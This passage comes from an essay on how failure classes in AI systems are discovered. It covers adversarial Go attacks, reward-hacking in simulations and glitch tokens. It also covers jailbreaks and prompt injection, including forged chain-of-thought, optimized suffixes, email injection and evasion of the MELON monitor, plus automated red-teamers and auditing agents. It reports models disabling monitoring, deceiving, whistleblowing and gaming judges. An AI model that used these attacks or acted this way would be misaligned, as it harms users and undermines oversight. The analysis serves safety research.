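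David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. In a ring, that information could go round repeatedly, so the network would count the same points several times and evaluate the ring as safe. The researchers found positions where changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring and dramatically changes KataGo's evaluation, even though it barely affects the game. These positions are consistent with Wu's explanation but don't prove it.

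Random testing would have found some of KataGo's weaknesses. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without looking ahead, lost every game to an opponent that chose random legal moves. But once the researchers had blocked the passing trick, none of the simple scripted opponents they tried did well against the final version, and finding the cyclic weakness took a search that learned.

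### From the machine to human players

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others later used the same method against several other leading programs.

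A machine found the weakness first and people then exploited it in new targets, which reverses the order in the claim. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the training method as a way to find vulnerabilities automatically.

People suspected that KataGo had blind spots. Michael Dennis, another of the researchers, had built a board position by hand that any human could win with a simple strategy, but KataGo lost from it 40% of the time in self-play. The position inspired the project, although it exposed a different weakness from the ring problem. Wang and colleagues learned of the ring problem only after training the adversary. They add that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently, which leaves open whether someone had already seen a program misjudge a ring.

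In 2020, Gleave and others described "adversarial policies", opponents trained to make another program play badly, and demonstrated them on simulated humanoid robots. By that definition, the cyclic attack is a variant of a class people had already defined. But "adversarial policy" names a method of attack and doesn't identify the victim's weakness. The concept helps someone decide to train an adversary, but not to test Go programs on rings or add rings to their training. Even under the broad definition, a machine still made the discovery, only earlier, because an automated search also produced the 2020 humanoid attacks.

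### Tests of defended versions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-picked positions with rings. The original adversary then lost all 400 test games against a version from May 2023. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of winning a game was below about 0.75%. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo looked further ahead than in the earlier test. The 0.75% limit therefore applied only to the original adversary and not to one that could adapt.

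Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | What the new adversary did | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on hand-picked rings, version of December 2023 | Got KataGo to give away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| The same, version of May 2024 | Used a larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
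| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Used a ring around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| The same | Used a long ring and left many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096 |
| A new network design, the vision transformer | Used a ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The Go program built on a vision transformer lost to cyclic attacks even though it had no convolutional network. Convolutional networks, which process a board through small neighbouring patches, had seemed a likely cause of the weakness because all the programs previously known to have it probably used them. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge rings correctly.

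Nearly all the attacks that worked well were variants of the cyclic attack. The exception was the "gift attack" in the first row, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which KataGo estimated a 98% chance of winning by move 24 and then lost this way.

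The starting point may have affected what this adversary learned. To encourage variety, the researchers started it from an early stage of training, before it had learned the cyclic attack, while most of the others started from adversaries that already used rings. But the adversary with the long ring also started from the early stage and still learned a cyclic attack, so a less biased start allows for a new kind of attack but does not guarantee one. The gift attack works much less well when KataGo looks further ahead.

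No newer test of defended Go programs seems to have appeared by October 2026, but work on automated search has continued. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that looks for game situations in which a trained program plays badly, without having to train an adversary first. It is designed to find varied failures, which might make it less likely to keep finding rings.

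### Flaws exploited in simulations

Optimizers have also found flaws when people only wanted a good solution to a problem and, unlike in the cases so far, were not trying to make the system fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

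One researcher wanted to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Evolution soon produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces that would have killed a real pilot, but the forces were so large that the simulator could not store the number and sometimes recorded zero.

In another case, students' programs in a university course competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved program learned to make moves extremely far from the centre. Its opponents tried to extend their model of the board to include these moves, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game.

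Nobody had listed either flaw before a machine found it, but if we classify them by cause, they are new instances of two old classes, number overflow and memory exhaustion. They belong to a new class only if we describe them more generally, as cases where someone falsely assumed that a high score means the task has been done. That description suggests checking success with a second measure that the optimizer does not see. Many optimizers produced such cases, and people pieced the class together from them over the years.

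These exploits were also harder to recognize as failures than the crashes found by fuzzing, because they looked like unusually good results until someone examined them. The aircraft controller could have passed as a success if its score had been plausible. The collection is poor evidence of how often such exploits occur, because its editors asked for surprising anecdotes on mailing lists.

### Glitch tokens

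Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so one can treat tokens as points in space and find which ones are close together.

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were working on a method that automatically generates prompts leading to a chosen answer. As part of this work, they used a standard algorithm to group tokens into clusters. Their *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that the same strange tokens kept appearing near the centres of the clusters and also lay closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space.

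When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 about these tokens, it often could not repeat them and sometimes answered with insults. Some tokens also made its answers vary at a setting that should always give the same answer. On 5 February 2023, the pair described this behaviour as a previously undocumented failure mode. The usual explanation is that the tokens entered the vocabulary from text that was largely missing from the model's later training, so the model never learned what to do with them.

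Rumbelow and Watkins may not have been the first to see this failure. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a post on Twitter dated 2 February, invited readers to make GPT-3 repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and credited another user with the token. Its author had already used such tokens to tell models apart. In Rumbelow and Watkins's case, the algorithm only drew attention to the tokens, and the odd answers came from prompts that people wrote out of curiosity.

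As in other cases, automated search followed. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and built GlitchHunter, a detector that looks for clusters among the tokens, the same clue that had first caught people's attention. Another detector, GlitchMiner, published at a conference in January 2026, searches with an optimizer. By October 2026 research had moved on to repairs. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, without retraining the model.

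### Outcome and cause in an oracle

An oracle can define failure by its cause or by its outcome. KASAN, the Linux kernel's memory checker, detects causes, such as the use of freed memory. Other oracles detect outcomes, such as a lost game, a wrong label or a suspiciously high score. A rule about outcomes can catch failure classes that nobody has described, as the crash rule did with the C shell's format string flaw.

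Such a rule also leaves people with more to explain. The passing trick, the cyclic attack and the gift attack all count as lost games, although they have little else in common. The same problem arose in an early experiment on glitch tokens, which measured how often models could repeat each token in the vocabulary. The failures included both true glitch tokens and ordinary word endings such as "ertain", which seem to fail for a different reason.

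The outcome must also be easy to judge. The rules of Go determine who won. Researchers could assume that an invisible change to a picture doesn't change its correct label. In the aircraft simulation, the score was wrong, so only a person could see the failure. Optimized jailbreak text is harder to judge than a game of Go because someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful.

| Question | Adversarial examples | Cyclic attack | Simulation exploits | Glitch tokens |
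|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | A machine, or people if evading spam filters counts | A machine, as far as the record shows | A machine, though the underlying bugs were of known kinds | Uncertain; an algorithm drew attention to the tokens |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | People, with a rule close to the class but no cause in mind | People, through the rules of Go | Nobody beforehand; people had only defined success | Nobody beforehand; people noticed odd answers |
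| Who chose where to search? | People looking for blind spots | People who suspected blind spots, but not this one | People trying to solve another problem | People studying something else |
| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People | People | People | People |

The cyclic attack is the best of these partial counterexamples. The rule that flagged it is centuries older than Go programs and contains no hint of the weakness, which also appeared in several programs built by different teams. The adversary could exploit rings, but it could not explain what was wrong with KataGo's evaluation of them. Pelrine and Wu explained the error by studying the adversary's games.

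## 2022 to 2026: Jailbreaks and prompt injection, from hand-made attacks to automated ones

The best-known attacks on language models fit the claim better than the Go attacks do. People first reported four main classes: role-play jailbreaks, prompt injection, gradual pressure over several messages, and very long prompts full of examples. Automated tools then generated instances of each. Two possible exceptions are the optimized nonsense suffixes of 2023 and an attack using forged reasoning that OpenAI credits to an automated attacker.

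A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads in outside material, such as a web page or an email, and wrongly treats as instructions. Some researchers also use the term for user messages that override the developer's instructions.

### Four classes that people reported

Role-play jailbreaks spread in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when Reddit users shared a prompt that asked the chatbot to play a character not bound by its rules. Such prompts exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions, including requests to stay in character, and its training to refuse harmful requests. In September 2023, the tool GPTFuzzer automated the search for these prompts. It used human-written jailbreaks as seeds and altered them in the manner of american fuzzy lop, the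 fuzzer Zalewski had used on bash.

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown examples on Twitter. The security company Preamble later said it had reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so data can act as instructions, as it did with format strings and Shellshock. By November 2022 researchers had published PromptInject, a framework that assembled such attacks from ready-made parts.

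Gradual pressure exploits the weight a model gives to the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Each message looks acceptable on its own, but together they lead to something the model would have refused at the start. Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft described this attack in April 2024, calling it Crescendo, and the same paper presented a program that automated it. Ordinary users had probably done something similar before.

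The fourth class exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Zeming Wei and colleagues showed in October 2023 that a few examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests make a model more likely to comply. Researchers at Anthropic showed in April 2024 that the effect keeps growing as the number of examples rises into the hundreds, which was possible because newer models accepted longer prompts. They called this many-shot jailbreaking and used a model to write the examples.

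| Class | First known public report | Early automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Goodside and Willison, September 2022 | PromptInject, November 2022 | Two months |
| Role-play | Reddit users, December 2022 | GPTFuzzer, September 2023 | Nine months |
| Gradual pressure | Russinovich and colleagues, April 2024 | A program in the same paper | None |
| Many examples | Zeming Wei and colleagues, October 2023, in a short form | Model-written examples in Anthropic's study, April 2024 | Six months |

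The delay disappeared for Crescendo because the researchers who discovered the attack needed a tool to measure how well it worked. That doesn't mean the tool helped them discover it.

### How automated red-teaming works

Most automated attack systems have four parts: an attacker model that writes prompts, a target model that answers them, a judge that scores the answers, and a list of harms for the attacker to aim for or attack styles for it to use. People's knowledge can enter through any of these parts, but it is easiest to see in the list.

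Rainbow Teaming, which researchers at Meta and two British universities published in February 2024, uses a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. The system has a model rewrite an existing prompt for another cell. A judge then compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in that cell, and the system keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. With ten harms and ten styles, the grid has 100 cells, and the search can fill them all without trying any style beyond the ten listed.

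WildTeaming, from the Allen Institute for AI and others in June 2024, extracted the tricks that users had tried in real chatbot conversations, grouped them into about 5,700 clusters, and used a model to combine them into new attacks. This source is broader than a researcher's list because it includes tricks nobody had written up. Users still invented the tricks, but software helped identify which prompts used the same one.

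A current example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the later training stages of its main models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe each round of its training:

1. The system selects an ordinary task, a target model, and one place where the attacker may put text, such as a single search result.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, for example getting the target to send private data to an outside address.
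3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads what the target did and revises the attack.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
5. A program or a judge model decides whether the final attack worked. The attacker earns a reward for success, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

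People choose the goals, the places and the rules for GPT-Red, but they don't have to give it a list of attack styles. Its oracle often checks only an outcome, such as whether the data left the system, so the search can in principle find a style that nobody listed, as the search against KataGo did.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on a few strategies. They got more variety by training it against many targets with different weaknesses. The attackers also learned to exploit the judge. One target had instructions not to use certain symbols, and the attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. As with the braking forces in the aircraft simulation, the attack succeeded only according to the score.

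Other recent systems rely more visibly on known methods. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains a small model to write attacks for goals it has not seen, but the seeds it learns from already include ways to disguise a request. Models and automatic detectors judge the results. The paper acknowledges that human evaluation would have been preferable, although for some goals only a specialist could tell whether an answer was harmful.

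*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that chooses and combines named attacks, including an automated version of Crescendo. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout model, the system made 674 attacks, of which 401 fully succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 253 were refused. The paper reports an overall success rate of 85%, but full and partial successes together make up only 62% of the attacks. The 85% figure presumably measures something else, such as the share of goals for which at least one attack worked.

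### The nonsense suffixes of 2023

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack that added a short string of tokens to a harmful request. An optimizer changed the string until the model was likely to start its answer by agreeing. The resulting strings looked like gibberish that no person would have written. Strings optimized on open models also worked on some commercial ones, just as pictures altered to fool one network had fooled others.

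Random testing could hardly have found these strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the optimizer takes 500 steps for a string of this length and tests 512 candidates at each step, or 256,000 in total.

The method had a forerunner in 2019, when Eric Wallace and colleagues used an optimizer to find "universal triggers", short token sequences that cause the same error in many different texts. One trigger made GPT-2 produce racist text regardless of the topic. Others reduced a classifier's accuracy on one kind of example from about 90% to under 1%. Wallace and Nikhil Kandpal, a co-author of that work, later helped lead the work on GPT-Red.

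The 2023 attack targeted models trained to refuse harmful requests. GPT-2 had no such training, so nobody could have used it to test whether a trigger would defeat refusals. The 2023 attack is a strong candidate for the first instance of a class defined as "optimized text that defeats refusal training". But its suffixes exploit the same weakness as adversarial examples and the 2019 triggers, so they are a variant if that weakness defines the class. The researchers also expected to find something like this, because they were deliberately applying a known idea to a new kind of model.

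The suffixes are therefore a weaker counterexample than the original adversarial examples, even though a machine produced every suffix. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, but puts optimized suffixes in a separate category for automated methods. Like the term "adversarial policy", that category describes how an attack is made and doesn't explain the victim's weakness.

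Optimized suffixes have also become less important in practice. Nasr and colleagues found that methods using gradients, which calculate how each change would affect the output, are still unreliable for language models, and they generally recommend attacks that search through readable text instead. Those searches tend to produce familiar ideas. Against one defence, their search produced an attack that presented the malicious task as a step the system had to complete before the user's request, which they call a common technique, and against another, the attacker invented a spy novel.

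### Claims of strategies found without human examples

Several recent papers describe automated systems that develop their own strategies. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a system that extracts strategies from its own attempts and refines them "without requiring any manual intervention or predefined templates". But such a system still relies on a language model trained on a great deal of text about jailbreaks, so strategies that seem new may come from that text. Kettle had this problem with web attacks, where many of the model's supposedly new ideas seemed to come from his own publications.

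*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (October 2026) reports that its automated attacker often made the target play an expert or a teacher, and notes that these prompts resemble known persona jailbreaks. The attacker may have reinvented the idea or reproduced it from its training data, and it is unclear from the prompts alone which happened.

Some systems reward novelty directly, but their definition of it is quite different from a new class. *AgenticRed* (2026) converts each successful prompt into a point in space, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The novelty of a prompt *p* is its average distance *d* from its *k* nearest neighbours among earlier successes:

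novelty(*p*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*.

By this measure, moving the same role-play from a hospital to a submarine could count as very novel, while a small change of wording that exploits an unknown weakness could count as hardly novel. Fuzzers have a similar problem when they sort crashes by function calls.

An older difficulty is making automated attacks both new and successful. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the time of its o1 models, observed that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

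AI agents have also tried to improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised programs that optimize adversarial text. The best programs beat more than 30 existing methods, but the researchers "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". They also warn that comparisons with untuned versions of older methods can make a contribution look newer than it is.

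OpenAI has made the strongest claims for automated discovery. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) reports that an automated attacker found "a new class of prompt-injection attacks" against the company's web browser. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacker could read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. According to the post, some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

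OpenAI's post doesn't explain what defines the new class. Its one detailed example is an email with hidden instructions, which is ordinary prompt injection. The email makes the browser's agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI emphasizes that the attacker could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks caused a single wrong action. This is a more dangerous effect, but it doesn't show that the attacks have a new cause.

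### The dispute over forged reasoning

Many current models write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, text from outside the model imitates this reasoning, and the model continues as if it had reached the conclusion itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this as a novel class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained against such attacks.

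People had found the same weakness independently. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call their version CoT Forgery. A model's input contains labels that mark each passage as coming from the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning and so on. The researchers suspected that models recognize a passage's source by its style rather than its label, and designed the attack to test this. A second model then wrote the forged reasoning for each request.

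They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rewrote the forged passages to keep the argument but remove the typical style, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is strong evidence that the attack depends far more on the style of the forged reasoning than on its argument.

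Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which label a passage had. They trained it on identical web text placed under each of the labels, so it could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which every passage had the user's label. The classifier still gave the passages written in the style of reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. This suggests that writing in the style of reasoning and labeling text as reasoning have similar effects on the model's internal state.

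Wallace and colleagues say the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and describe Ye's March 2026 paper as concurrent. But Ye and Cui had presented the idea earlier, in a red-teaming contest that OpenAI ran on one of its open models. According to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by another participant, ndurner, their entry appended an invented policy discussion to the user's request. They had probably submitted it by 27 August 2025, when *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the Munich research centre MCML, announced another team's ranking.

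OpenAI has not published when GPT-Red discovered the attack. In July 2026 it wrote that it had trained GPT-Red's precursors over the previous six months, although it evidently had some kind of trained attacker by December 2025. Given these dates, people probably found the attack first. GPT-Red could still have found it independently, since there is no evidence that it had access to the contest entry. To check, outsiders would need to know when GPT-Red first produced the attack and what its training data contained.

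Whether forged reasoning counts as a new class also depends on how broadly the class is described. Earlier attacks had imitated system messages or invented past replies from the model, so forged reasoning is a variant of a broader class, text made to look as if it comes from a trusted source. The narrower description suggests its own test and defence, so it meets the rule for a class. Ye and colleagues prefer the broader one because it also explains ordinary prompt injection. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model was least confused about the source of the text to 70% when it was most confused.

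| Question | The four early classes | Optimized suffixes | Forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | People | A machine, in 2019 or earlier | Probably people (Ye and Cui); a machine too, by OpenAI's account |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | People | People, with a rule about the model's answer and not its cause | People, in both discoveries |
| Who chose where to search? | People | People who expected text to have adversarial examples | Ye and Cui suspected this weakness; OpenAI's researchers chose prompt injection in general |
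| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People | People, mostly before the search | People |

If GPT-Red did find forged reasoning without having read about it, this would be a good partial counterexample. Its training goals were outcomes such as stolen data, with no hint that the target might mistake outside text for its own reasoning. Forged reasoning appeared only after the targets had learned to resist the simple attacks from early in training. Even so, Ye and colleagues supplied the general explanation.

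### Comparisons of people and machines

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice platform run by their company, Dreadnode. In each of its 30 challenges, the user tries to get a model to do something specific, usually reveal a secret. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

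Users decided for themselves whether to automate, so the comparison is not an experiment. Those who could write a program may also have been more skilled or more determined. More than half of the 347 "automated" cases were hybrids, in which someone worked partly by hand. These succeeded less often (63.1%) than purely automated ones (76.9%). It was also not always clear which sessions were automated. The researchers started with simple rules, such as counting any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, and used language models to classify harder cases.

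The number of attempts alone could produce much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and at least one of 472 almost always would. This is only an illustration, because the real challenges varied widely in difficulty. Mulla and colleagues also found that successful manual users were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated users, but they point out that people don't write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in a minute.

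Nasr and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result when they attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, usually in tests with a fixed set of old attacks or with weak automated ones. Using only existing ideas, the researchers carefully adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The low rates had therefore been evidence about particular attacks, not about jailbreaks or prompt injection in general.

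On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in 100%. A scenario counted as solved if any participant succeeded. If each of 500 people had an independent chance of just 1%, the group would still succeed 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The result shows that the search missed attacks that existed, but it gives little evidence about how one expert compares with one program.

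The search did find one attack tailored to a specific defence when it had enough information. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time. With one, it soon produced attacks that told the model to behave harmlessly if it was only summarizing, and success rose to 95%. The search found a way to exploit the defence's assumption, but people had already stated that assumption in the MELON paper.

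GPT-Red produced the most striking result in favour of machines. OpenAI recreated a 2025 prompt injection competition and reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the human participants. GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target, and it often received detailed scores and sometimes a record of everything the target did in response. Access to the target explains part of the difference, because an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it.

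It is also unclear whether 13% is the right number to compare with 84%. The paper describes the human figure as an average success rate, while OpenAI's post describes it as a share of scenarios. If 13% is the chance that one human attack works, at least one of 13 independent attacks would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.87¹³). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

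All three comparisons measure success at goals set in advance, so noticing a failure outside those goals would not count. Human testers noticed such a failure when they found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that the field has no standard definition of success even for ordinary red-teaming. Researchers agree even less on how to measure the discovery of new classes of failure.

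One way to test whether an automated attacker can discover a failure class would be to use a model whose training data ends before the class became public, leave the class out of its instructions and seeds, and see whether it finds an instance. Experts who did not build the attacker could then judge which of its successes share a new cause. Forged reasoning would be a suitable class, with August 2025 as the cut-off. Kettle's rediscovery test for web techniques came close to this design, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published an equivalent for jailbreaks or prompt injection.

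## 2025 to 2026: Auditing agents and the unauthorized intrusions of mid-2026

An auditing agent is an AI system that probes another model for unwanted behaviour with little human direction. Auditing agents can look for much more than jailbreaks, such as deceiving a user or switching off a monitoring tool, so they seem more likely than other automated tests to find an unfamiliar class of failure. So far, though, nearly all their reported findings fit descriptions that people had written beforehand. The most serious failure of 2026, a series of break-ins by AI agents under evaluation, became public because a victim reported one of them.

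### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source auditing tool that uses one model as the auditor and another as the judge. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test in a few sentences.
2. The auditor plays everyone the target model deals with and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
3. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
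4. The judge scores the transcript on 36 scales, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones.

One seed tests for a failure that its writer had already imagined in detail. The auditor poses as a hospital administrator, and the target finds a memo saying that managers will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The target also has access to a file that controls the monitoring. The auditor observes whether the target disables the monitoring before recommending an expensive treatment.

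Other seeds are more open. One tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows and to try to make the target misbehave, without naming a particular failure. But Anthropic recommends detailed seeds because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, though good at turning one seed into many similar ones. This matches the claim that machines find variants of the failure classes people discover. The advice dates from October 2025, however, and newer models may need less help, as they did in Kettle's rediscovery test.

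Petri's scoring leaves more room for unexpected failures. Most of the scales cover specific behaviours that had come up in Anthropic's earlier research, such as self-preservation, but the "misaligned behavior" scale is a deliberate catch-all. The judge can use it to flag a failure that has no scale of its own, much as the crash rule flagged the C shell's format string flaw.

A catch-all criterion is harder to apply consistently than a crash rule. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the written criteria excluded it. They seemed to do this less often after Anthropic added extra scales, such as "disappointing behavior", for anything else that stood out. GPT-5 also appeared to rate OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

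### What Petri found

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The main behaviors it found were deception, subversion of oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with harmful requests. All were known concerns, and seeds like the hospital example were designed to provoke them.

Anthropic observed whistleblowing while running the full set of seeds, when some models acting as agents inside fictional companies sent evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic had already described this behaviour in May 2025, in the Claude 4 system card (a report published with the model), so whistleblowing does not seem to be an exception.

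More surprisingly, models sometimes reported companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Petri's transcripts had led researchers to suspect that models were responding to narrative patterns more than to any real harm, and the researchers designed these cases to test this.

People have since extended the list. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from noticing they are being tested. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170 seeds. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

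In a July 2026 post, Anthropic describes a broader search, in which researchers imagined situations where an agent could do harm and ran them through Petri. The four resulting case studies concern sabotaged code, help with fraud, falsified monitoring labels and coaching of whistleblowers. The researchers did not specify in advance which failure would appear, but they did choose the situations.

### Bloom and the investigator agents

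*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with a narrower purpose, which is to measure how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher has specified. The tool generates scenarios, plays them out, scores each conversation from 1 to 10 and reports the share that score at least 7. A setting controls how varied the scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten separate ideas and four variations on each.

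Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure them. They released results on 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a model's tendency to favour itself when judging options. Bloom isn't designed to report a behaviour that nobody has described.

One test produced an unplanned finding. The researchers instructed models to show ten odd habits and checked whether Bloom could tell each one from the ordinary version of the model. It succeeded for nine. The tenth habit was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. Nobody had planted this flaw, but the researchers found it only because self-promotion was already on their list.

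Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built agents that work backwards from an answer. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write a prompt that makes a target give a chosen answer. The answer can be an exact phrase or anything that fits a description. Ordinary training often settles on one trick, such as "repeat after me". Each new round of training therefore penalizes prompts that earlier rounds would have written. In simplified form, the score of a prompt *x* for an answer *y* is

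log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ log *q*(*x* | *y*),

where *p* is the chance that the target gives the answer, *q* is the chance that the earlier investigators would have written this prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that "repeat after me" works 90% of the time and the earlier investigators would write it half the time. Another prompt, which leads into the phrase naturally, works 60% of the time, but they would write it only once in a thousand attempts. Without the penalty, the first prompt scores higher. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are about 0.24 and 2.94, so training favours the second.

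This method finds new ways to produce an answer, but people still choose the answers to look for. In these experiments, the targets included a standard set of harmful requests and descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychology manual. On a subset of the harmful requests, the investigators succeeded every time against a small Llama model.

### A catalogue of odd behaviour

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to collect more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models. The patterns range from harmless ones, such as making up a name for the user, to dangerous ones, such as encouraging self-harm.

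A judge model used a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each answer showed the behaviour in question. The search exploited any gaps in these lists. An early version, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People reviewed the results over several rounds, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's decisions matched theirs.

Software then grouped similar prompts, and a model ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were. This automated part of the sorting that people usually do, but grouping prompts doesn't reveal why they work, so the 1,300 patterns could have far fewer causes. Syzbot's crash titles have the same limitation.

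The finding most likely to fall outside the list is an answer in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. It fits none of Chowdhury and colleagues' broad headings, such as harmful advice and misinformation. They do not say whether they had specified language switching in advance, and they have no good explanation for it. Either way, it is a variant of a known oddity, because DeepSeek had reported in January 2025 that one of its models mixed languages while reasoning.

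### The "spiritual bliss" state

A stronger candidate is the "spiritual bliss" state in conversations between two copies of Claude. With little or no steering, these conversations tend to move from philosophy and consciousness to mutual gratitude, then to mantras and spiral emojis, and finally to near silence. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* credits an automated red-teaming agent with uncovering this state.

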